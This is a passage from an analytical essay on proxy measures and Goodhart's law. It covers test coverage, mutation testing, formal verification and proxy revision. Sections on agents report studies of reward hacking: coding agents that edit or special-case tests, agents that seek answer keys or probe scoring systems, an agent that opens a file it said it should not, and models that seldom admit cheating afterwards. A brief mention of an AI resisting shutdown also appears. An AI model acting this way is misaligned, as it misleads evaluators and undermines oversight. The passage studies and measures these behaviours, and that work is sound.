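Nobody can count the bugs that a set of tests, or *test suite*, has missed, so programmers judge suites by proxies too. One is the *mutation score*. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a deleted instruction. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and its score is the share of mutants it kills. For the burglar alarm, one mutant might replace "door or window open" with "door and window open". A suite that tested the alarm only with both open and with both closed would not kill this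 mutant.

Mutation testing has its own oracle problem, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, if a loop counts up from zero by ones and stops when the count equals ten, changing the condition to "at least ten" has no effect. No test can detect that mutant, and no algorithm can identify every mutant of this kind.

*Code coverage* is quicker to measure and more popular. Its simplest form, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, since a suite can't find a bug in code it never runs. But tests can also run a line without revealing its bugs. For example, a single test with a nonzero count covers a line that divides a total by that count, but the line will still fail when the count is zero. The newsletter post *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* notes that coverage diverges from thorough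 testing when the same lines need tests for many different properties, or when the worst bugs arise from how parts of a system interact.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked how well a test suite's coverage predicts its ability to catch faults. For five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, they built 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests. The suites ranged from 3 to 3,000 tests, and their effectiveness was measured as the share of mutants they killed. With suites of all sizes pooled, the rank correlations between coverage and effectiveness ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the suite with more coverage was always more effective.

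A bigger suite covers more code and kills more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared suites of the same size. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite and the type of coverage. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one close to what American aviation rules require for the most critical software, were no better at predicting mutants killed than the simple kind.

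Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it reached, by counting only the mutants in that code. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation between coverage and this measure was −0.35, even before they controlled for suite size. Its higher-coverage suites tended to catch a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

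Their study has two weaknesses as evidence for that advice. They treated every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent to the original program. This excluded up to 35% of the mutants, and some of those excluded were probably real faults. They also drew the tests at random, so the study can't show what happens when programmers try to raise coverage.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, reached a more favourable result. It examined a large set of open-source projects, on the grounds that developers normally evaluate one suite rather than compare several. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than any other type of coverage.

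Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who included an author from each 2014 paper, tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They objected to holding suite size fixed. A developer who wants more coverage writes more tests, and the larger suite then catches more faults. If coverage helps this way, comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the benefit researchers are trying to measure.

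Their own experiment used 231 real faults from Java programs instead of mutants. For each fault, they built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it covered something new. These suites were more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size. Until coverage reached its maximum, the coverage-based suites did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants.

Chen and colleagues also cut down suites that had caught a fault. When they kept only enough tests to preserve full coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to catch the fault, but most suites still caught it when they kept enough to kill the same mutants. Coverage is therefore a good guide to which test to add next, but two suites with the same coverage can differ greatly in what they catch. A manager who rewards only coverage gives programmers no reason to prefer the better suite.

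### Proofs and their specifications

In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra argued that there are far too many inputs to test, so a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. *Formal verification* puts this into practice. Programmers write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Another program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the proof.

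A recent example is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A property-based test could check this for a million random files, but the theorem covers every file under that size. However, a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, and it would be useless because the files would be no smaller. The proof is therefore only as useful as the specification is accurate in stating the goal.

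Bugs can also lie outside the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip with automatically generated inputs over a weekend in 2026. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file listed as containing several exabytes of data could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads file headers. It also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The tools looked for crashes and misuse of memory, so they would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong file without crashing. The theorem rules out that error, provided that the runtime and the proof checker work as intended.

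The checker can be wrong as well. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a fault that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even if the statement was false. In September Lean fixed three more faults that developers had found in the same part of the system by using AI to attack it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

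| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the 11 bugs was in code that read data from the network. The code assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when it didn't. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for them during more than eight months of study. Established unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The three verified systems were research prototypes, and failing to find a bug doesn't prove that there is none, but this is good evidence that verification works where programmers apply it.

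godelski's phrase about narrowing down where the bugs can be describes these systems better than it describes ordinary tests. If the proof holds, any remaining bugs must be in the specification, the tools or the unverified code, and people can direct their tests there. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests that covered only those parts and detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Some of the faults were in the specifications. The specification for IronFleet, one of the three systems, did not require each request to take effect exactly once. If the network delivered the same request twice, a program could add one to a counter twice and still meet the specification.

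The verified cryptographic library HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use, has had similar trouble. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the library's developers twice found bugs in the high-level specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. Presumably the code had followed the wrong specification. Bugs turned up more often in 1,800 lines of unverified C, a tiny part of a library with about 135,000 lines of generated code.

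Symbolic Software found a specification error in libcrux, a newer library from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, which the post calls CE Labs. The error concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. One step expands a number x of d bits into a larger number. The standard requires

(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

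Adding half the divisor before dividing and rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1664, which is the right amount in the reverse step, where the divisor is 3329. With one bit, 0 should expand to 0, but the specification expanded it to 832. The specification and the standard disagree on every input at four sizes and on about 31% of inputs at 11 bits, though Symbolic Software claims that they disagree on every input at all five sizes.

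The working code had the correct formula. Symbolic Software traces the faulty specification to August 2024 and reports that nobody noticed the error because the build process accepted the proof connecting the specification to the code without checking that proof. A real attempt at the proof would have failed, since the code and the specification computed different things. Testing the specification on an input of zero would also have exposed the error.

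The two companies are in open dispute. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The ML-KEM error may be an exception, depending on whether "verified code" includes a specification and a proof that nobody ran. Later in 2026, *Verification Theatre*, by Symbolic Software's Nadim Kobeissi, listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

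At least they could settle which formula was right, because ML-KEM has a published standard that both sides accept.

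## What is a passed test worth when the program was optimised to pass it?

A passed test is good evidence that a program is correct only if wrong programs usually fail it. How often they fail depends partly on the tests and partly on how people wrote the programs.

Suppose programmers submit 1,000 programs, half of which are correct, and correct programs always pass the tests. Suppose also that the programmers didn't know the tests and 5% of the wrong programs pass. Then 525 programs pass and 500 of them are correct, so a program that passes is 95% likely to be correct. Now suppose the programs come from an optimiser, a person or algorithm that keeps changing a program until it passes, and 80% of the wrong ones pass. Then 900 programs pass and 500 of them are correct, so passing the same tests raises the probability that a program is correct from 50% to only 56%.

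The odds that a program is correct start at 1 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by

(share of correct programs that pass) / (share of wrong programs that pass)

This ratio is 20 without the optimiser and 1.25 with it. If the ratio is 1, a pass carries no information, and if it is below 1, a pass is evidence that the program is wrong.

An optimiser can get a wrong program past a test without cheating if it makes enough attempts. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of 32 will pass. Real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, so it would usually take more attempts than that.

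Optimising can also make more of the programs correct, because a programmer who sees a test fail often finds the fault and repairs it. If this raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 90%, and 80% of the wrong ones still passed, a program that passed would be 92% likely to be correct. But knowing how good the programmers were would already justify 90% confidence, so the passed test would add only two percentage points.

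### What the tests don't check

Wrong programs can often pass tests even when nobody is trying to get round them. HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 short programming problems for language models, averaged fewer than ten tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They had ChatGPT write some difficult inputs, generated many variants of them automatically, and compared each program's output with that of the benchmark's reference solution. One of ChatGPT's programs, which had to return the items that two lists share in sorted order, had passed all the original tests but was wrong. It sorted the items correctly, then put them into a kind of collection that doesn't preserve order.

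Across 26 models, the extra tests cut pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the scoring allowed. They also moved two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT ahead of it in the ranking, and some of the reference solutions turned out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues then cut the suite to about 16 tests per problem with little loss by keeping tests that added something, such as catching a wrong program that the others missed. The models are now obsolete, but the study is a useful baseline for how many wrong programs pass a small test suite before anyone optimises against it.

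More tests don't help with something that none of them checks. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a file editor, gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and tries to fix it. The fix is then run against tests the agent hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others are regression tests, which should pass both before and after.

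*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements.

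To estimate that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would therefore get 50%.

Maintainers rejected some of the changes that passed because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so it doesn't follow that half the changes that passed were wrong. Readability is an omitted feature here, since it matters to the project but can't be measured by a test that only runs the code. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR concludes that the benchmark score overstates how much acceptable code agents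 produce unaided, not that they are incapable of writing it.

### Agents that get round the tests

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a reward or test without doing the intended task. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety gives the example of an agent that has to produce a 3D rendering and might fake one with an image generator.

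*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents do this. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. If the task is to write a function that identifies prime numbers, the test might require it to reject 7. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were inconsistent with it. Since a correct program always fails, any pass must come from violating the task.

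GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off algorithm problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. Others also wrote code that treated the tested cases specially or interfered with how the test compared answers.

If wrong programs in the example of 1,000 passed at these three rates, we could be 57%, 65% and 97% confident, respectively, that a program that passed was correct. These figures are rough, because an agent may behave differently when a task has no honest solution. But they suggest that the value of a pass can depend heavily on the setting, even when the same model wrote the code.

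How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting algorithm problems from 92% to 1%, but another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on 33% of them. Letting agents resubmit failed attempts up to ten times raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating on those tasks from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the algorithm problems, but only 42–65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

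An audit of cybersecurity tests comes closer to estimating what a pass is worth on tasks that agents can solve honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so about 63% of passes were honest solutions. Of the attempts without an honest solution, about 21% passed by cheating. Some of the models that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this 21% is not quite the pass rate for agents that lacked the skill.

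The strictest warning in the study cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and agents switched from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found much less cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of the records.

In these cybersecurity tasks, an agent has to recover a hidden string of text. A string that the agent looked up is as correct as one it worked out, but it is poor evidence of the agent's skill. This matters to someone choosing an agent, though someone who only wants the answer may not care.

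A benchmark can be easy to exploit even if the agents tested on it don't exploit it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built solely to exploit the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks. It scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. The team attributed this to poor isolation between the agents and the systems that scored them. If every wrong program used that agent's exploits on one of the first six benchmarks, a pass would be almost no evidence that a program was right. But ordinary agents may never have used these weaknesses, and an honest score on a badly protected benchmark is still evidence of skill if someone can check how the agent got it.

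### How often agents cheat

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests whether agents from several developers take such opportunities. In most of its ten categories of task, the files contain a clue that leads to an answer key, a rival's work or other help that an honest worker would not use. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use that help, but not if it only finds the clue. In the software category, agents have to fix a problem in a project whose history contains the reference solution, and they cheat if they look for it.

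| Agent | Cheating in software engineering (%) | Cheating in mathematical research (%) | Average of ten categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 62 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 82 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 92 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 90 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 53 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 95 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68 | 52 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 98 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15 | 98 | 78 |

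A clean record in software doesn't predict how an agent will behave in other categories. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the reference solution to a software problem, but it tried to cheat in 95% of the mathematics runs. The averages give every category equal weight, including one that measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to cheat in typical work.

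Phan and colleagues criticise ImpossibleBench because an agent that meets contradictory tests may reasonably try to repair them and say so. They designed the tasks in their own benchmark, CheatBench, to look possible. The two benchmarks also give very different pictures of GPT-5, which never cheated in CheatBench's software category. They would roughly agree if they measured the same quality, but CheatBench counts looking up a solution, while ImpossibleBench counts passing a test that contradicts the task. An agent's willingness to do one may be a poor guide to its willingness to do the other. CheatBench agrees better with Gray Swan, a safety firm, on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan found reward hacking in 62.8% of its scenarios, not far from CheatBench's average of 75%.

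The cheating rates also change with the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of runs with its developer's own software, excluding the category about opinions, and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. A buyer whose set-up differs from the benchmark's may therefore get an agent that behaves very differently.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they planted. They also hope that the benchmark "makes reliable, honest behavior a target of progress". If developers train agents to score well on it, an agent could learn to pass up planted opportunities without becoming more honest elsewhere.

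### Tests that reject correct work

The example of 1,000 programs assumed that correct programs always pass, but on real benchmarks correct programs often fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

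In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests checked for a function name that the description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required work beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

Suppose the tests in the example reject 20% of correct programs, while the optimiser gets 80% of the wrong ones through. Then 400 correct programs and 400 wrong ones pass, so a pass gives no information about whether a program is correct. If the tests reject more than 20% of correct programs, a pass makes a program less likely to be correct.

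Something like this may have happened on the flawed problems. OpenAI found that models from three developers could recall the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks, presumably because they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. A capable agent that had never seen the solution would probably fail such a task, so a pass suggests memory more than skill.

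OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, only about 70% are sound, and at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. This doesn't prove that the agents cheated, because some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents found 4.1%.

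OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in explaining away their failures. The audit of SWE-bench Verified also looked only at problems that o3 had trouble solving, so it was much more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. Its 59.4% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems have tests that are too easy to pass.

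### How far the comparison holds

godelski's comparison works best for a program that someone wrote for its own sake and tested afterwards. It gets weaker as passing the test becomes the purpose of writing the program, which is the usual position of a proxy that people have turned into a target.

A passed test still shows that the program gives the right answer in the case tested, provided that nobody has tampered with the test. Six tests of the burglar alarm narrowed 256 possible functions to four, and they do so even if the program merely stores the six expected answers. Programmers normally expect a program that gets six cases right to get the other two right for the same reason, but optimising for the tests undermines that expectation, so the tests rule out bugs only in the cases they cover. Similarly, pupils drilled on 20 exam questions can answer those 20, but their marks no longer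 show much about the other 480.

A failed test can still be informative after optimisation has made a pass uninformative. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and the optimiser gets 80% of the wrong ones through a test that passes every correct program. 100 programs still fail, and all of them are wrong. Similarly, a school that does badly in an exam it has drilled its pupils for is probably in trouble, even if a good result would prove little. A proxy that is being optimised for can therefore be more useful as a warning than as proof of success. But this depends on the test not rejecting good work. If it also rejected 20% of the correct programs, half of the programs that failed would be correct.

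The practice of keeping permanent tests for known faults carries over reasonably well from software to other fields. A programmer can keep the calendar's test for 29 February, but an optimiser could store the right answer for that one date. She should therefore vary the year, much as Liu and colleagues generated variants of their inputs. Health inspectors who learn that a hospital lowered its death count by turning away the sickest patients can likewise check its admissions every year. In both cases, people have to describe the fault well enough to recognise it when it returns in a slightly different form.

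Hidden tests carry over too, but they have a drawback. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks, probably because the tests had helped them find faults in their code. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the honest performance and stopped some kinds of cheating. A school gets similar protection by keeping its questions secret until the exam. This works only while they stay secret, which is a risk for SWE-bench because it hid its tests from the agents but drew its tasks from public projects. Hidden tests can also leave things out. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed tests the agents never saw.

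A programmer who finds a bug can usually rerun the program on the same input, watch it fail, and check that her repair works, but a health minister can't rerun last year with a different waiting-time target. In CAST, the heart-drug trial, researchers needed a placebo group to detect the extra deaths. Harm from a social proxy can therefore continue for much longer before anyone traces it to the proxy.

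Ordinary programs also differ from schools because they don't change their behaviour when someone has a stake in the result. AI agents are less like ordinary programs in this respect, so judging software they write is in some ways more like judging a school than testing a program. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against "other players" instead of beating the best chess algorithms. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step. Testers can't rely on asking agents whether they cheated, either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to cheat, and that when asked afterwards they admitted wrongdoing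 less than half the time.

The comparison is weakest where people have no agreed test oracle. Everyone accepts that a calendar should not crash on 29 February, but two people can look at the same hiring figures and disagree about whether they are fair. However, people sometimes disagree about software and agree about social programmes. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, while nearly everyone would recognise a smallpox outbreak as a failure of a vaccination programme. People who agree on what failure looks like can use each failure to build a better test, but in a case like hiring, someone has to decide what counts as fair before anyone can test for it.

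## Under what conditions does revising a proxy keep it useful?

Physicists have spent centuries improving the thermometer, a proxy they could never compare with temperature itself. A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, and its maker has to assume how that height depends on temperature. To check the assumption, he would need another way of knowing the temperature, which he doesn't have. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people worked around it.

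### Thermometers

Early makers marked 0 where the liquid stood in freezing water and 100 where it stood in boiling water, then divided the distance between them into equal steps. Lecture notes from NYU on Chang's book reproduce a comparison of three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them to. At most one of the liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and the table doesn't show which one, if any, does.

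In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing to know the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. A bath has only one temperature, so if two mercury thermometers made from different glass give different readings in it, at least one must be wrong. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, while air thermometers still agreed when Regnault changed the density of the air inside. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that this consistency was a minimum condition for treating temperature as a quantity at all.

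Passing the test didn't prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments can agree while sharing the same error. Other NYU notes on the book point out that Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and that he tested only up to about 340°C. He could also have kept varying other features of the instruments indefinitely. Mapping Ignorance describes the decision to stop as a matter of trained judgement.

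Agreement is better evidence when the instruments work in different ways. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Their agreement is still evidence, because methods that depend on different physical effects are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

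Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People first accepted thermometers because their readings roughly matched sensations of hot and cold, and then used the readings to correct those sensations. Later, physicists used the theory of heat to correct the thermometers.

A school can apply Regnault's method by giving its pupils two exams on the same syllabus. If they do much better on the one that resembles last year's paper, their marks on it probably owe something to familiarity with that paper. The school can learn this without knowing how much history the pupils know. The comparison between the Texas test and the federal one worked similarly. But teachers can benefit from high marks, a problem that doesn't arise with thermometers. A teacher who knows the style of both exams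 can drill pupils for both, and then the marks will agree and both will be too high.

### Repairing an omission

Revising a proxy can help a great deal even if the new version is still wrong. In the example with happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, where the goal is *x* + *y* and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, maximising *x* alone gives a goal value of 4.25 out of a possible 6.64. Now suppose someone notices that beauty is missing and adds it to the proxy at only half its true weight:

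new proxy = x + y/2

The optimiser then stops when happiness has twice beauty's share of the resources, because an extra unit of happiness counts twice as much in the proxy. At that point *x* = 3.74, *y* = 2.74 and the goal value is 6.47. The revision has recovered 93% of the loss, even with a badly wrong weight. Giving beauty twice its true weight would do equally well. Even a tenth of the true weight would raise the goal value to 5.05, recovering a third of the loss.

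The example favors rough revisions. Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as much effort as the last, so a small weight is enough to restore a feature that has become easy to improve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes problems where a slightly wrong proxy, one that rewards something useful only as a means, can still lead to very bad results.

For instance, suppose a laboratory earns 100 points for each cure it finds, and each cure takes 50 months, so it averages 2 points a month. Finding cures takes money, so someone adds 5 points for each month spent raising it. The laboratory now scores most by only raising money. Cutting the bonus to 3 points makes the proxy more accurate but doesn't change what the laboratory does, while cutting it to 1 makes the laboratory look for cures again. Someone who revised the proxy in small steps might give up after the first cut,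 even though the next would have worked.

Successfully fixing one omission can also hide another. If we add a third feature, friendship (*z*), the goal becomes *x* + *y* + *z* and the resource limit becomes 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24.

| Proxy | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| *x* + *y* | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

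Adding beauty to the proxy raises the goal value from 4.46 to 7.05, but friendship remains at zero. An official who tracks only happiness and beauty sees their total reach its maximum. Spending resources on friendship would then be the best change available, but it would lower the total she tracks from 7.05 to 6.

Optimising the repaired proxy may even leave people worse off than optimising nothing. If they start with 2.5 of each feature, the goal value is 7.5. Maximising *x* + *y* raises the official's total from 5 to 7.05 but lowers the goal value to 7.05.

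### Choosing a new proxy at every step

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed proxy drives the features it omits to their lowest values. They also studied what happens when a person can replace the proxy. In their model, the person looks at the world at regular intervals and either keeps the current proxy, gives the machine a new one or switches the machine off.

This isn't enough by itself. Before she next looks, the machine might destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. If she has to guard against the worst case, her best choice is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only when it needs the resources for something the proxy measures.

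The person then has to decide what to put in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as

(gain in the goal from a little more of the feature) / (resources that it uses)

which is roughly how much good the next unit of resources would do there. Suppose the proxy can count only a few features, and she chooses the most sensitive ones. For a while, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal, because the machine is taking resources from where they do less good and spending them where they do more. As it goes on, the sensitivities change, and she has to choose again. The improvement is guaranteed only if she can do so before the machine has moved too far, so the machine mustn't change the world too quickly for her to react.

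That procedure improves the state but may not reach the best one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach it by putting the most and the least sensitive features in the proxy and holding everything else fixed. Suppose the three-feature example starts with 4 units of happiness and 2 each of beauty and friendship. In this example, the scarcest feature is always the most sensitive, because adding a unit of it takes the fewest resources.

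| Step | Features in the proxy | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | Happiness, beauty | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 8.64 |
| 2 | Happiness, friendship | 2.81 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 8.94 |
| 3 | Happiness, beauty | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 8.98 |

One more step brings the goal value to within 0.01 of the best possible, 9, even though no proxy counted more than two of the three features. The proof also requires other conditions, including that the goal has no increasing returns to its features and satisfies Compactness.

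Neth objects that the procedure requires measurements that people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. Any feature might become the most or least sensitive, so the person has to be able to measure all of them. She also has to know how the goal responds to each feature to work out the sensitivities. Holding the other features fixed is difficult too, since she may be unable to tell whether they have changed. Neth also considers Compactness too strong a condition.

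The first of these demands is easier to meet in practice than it sounds. People often use a proxy because measuring the goal is expensive, but they may still be able to afford to measure it once a year. A head teacher may also be able to judge that another hour would do more good in history than in mathematics without putting a number on either. But nobody can rank a feature that nobody has thought of, such as friendship in the example, and Neth's objection rules out using the theorem as a guarantee in such cases.

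### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule. People build the best proxy they can and optimise it until the goal starts to fall. They then stop, look for a better proxy and repeat. They don't have to measure every feature, or even say how good things are, as long as they can tell whether things are getting better or worse. But the rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state. They may not even improve on the starting point, because the goal could fall as soon as they begin.

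The timing of a revision matters a great deal. Suppose the goal involves only happiness and beauty, and the world starts with 2 of happiness and 4 of beauty. The optimiser adds half a unit of happiness a month, taking the resources from beauty. The goal value starts at 6, rises to 6.34, 6.58 and 6.62 over the first three months, and is back to 6 after four. Someone with monthly figures first sees a fall in the fourth month, so if she stops the optimiser then, she has gained nothing. If her figures arrive a month late, beauty has reached zero before she sees the fall, and the goal value is 4.25. With weekly figures, she could have stopped the optimiser at about 6.6.

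Neth admits that it's often hard to know whether the goal is rising or falling, especially when effects are delayed. Even a visible fall may have another cause. A health service might be helping patients during an epidemic that makes them sicker overall, and stopping the service would make things worse. People also have to be able to stop pursuing the proxy. A law or contract may require them to carry on, and Neth notes that an AI system might resist being switched off.

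*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy, for agents that learn by collecting rewards. The rule doesn't require observing the goal. The paper represents the proxy reward and the true reward as directions and measures how different they are by the angle between them. At 0°, both rewards rank every way of behaving in the same order.

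Early in training, the agent can move almost straight in the direction of the proxy, so a small change in its behaviour brings a large gain. Then it runs into limits on what it can do and has to slide along them, and the same amount of change brings less. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin(θ) × the largest possible gain per unit

where θ is the largest angle that there could be between the proxy and the true reward. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain per unit falls below half its maximum. Beyond that point the agent is moving at more than 60° to the proxy, so a true reward 30° further away could be falling. With a more accurate proxy, where θ is 10°, training can continue until the gain is down to 17% of the maximum.

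Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on randomly generated problems, such as finding a path across a grid. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With it, this never happened. But the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, so it often stops when the actual one would have kept rising. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, though it might be worth accepting where a fall would be disastrous.

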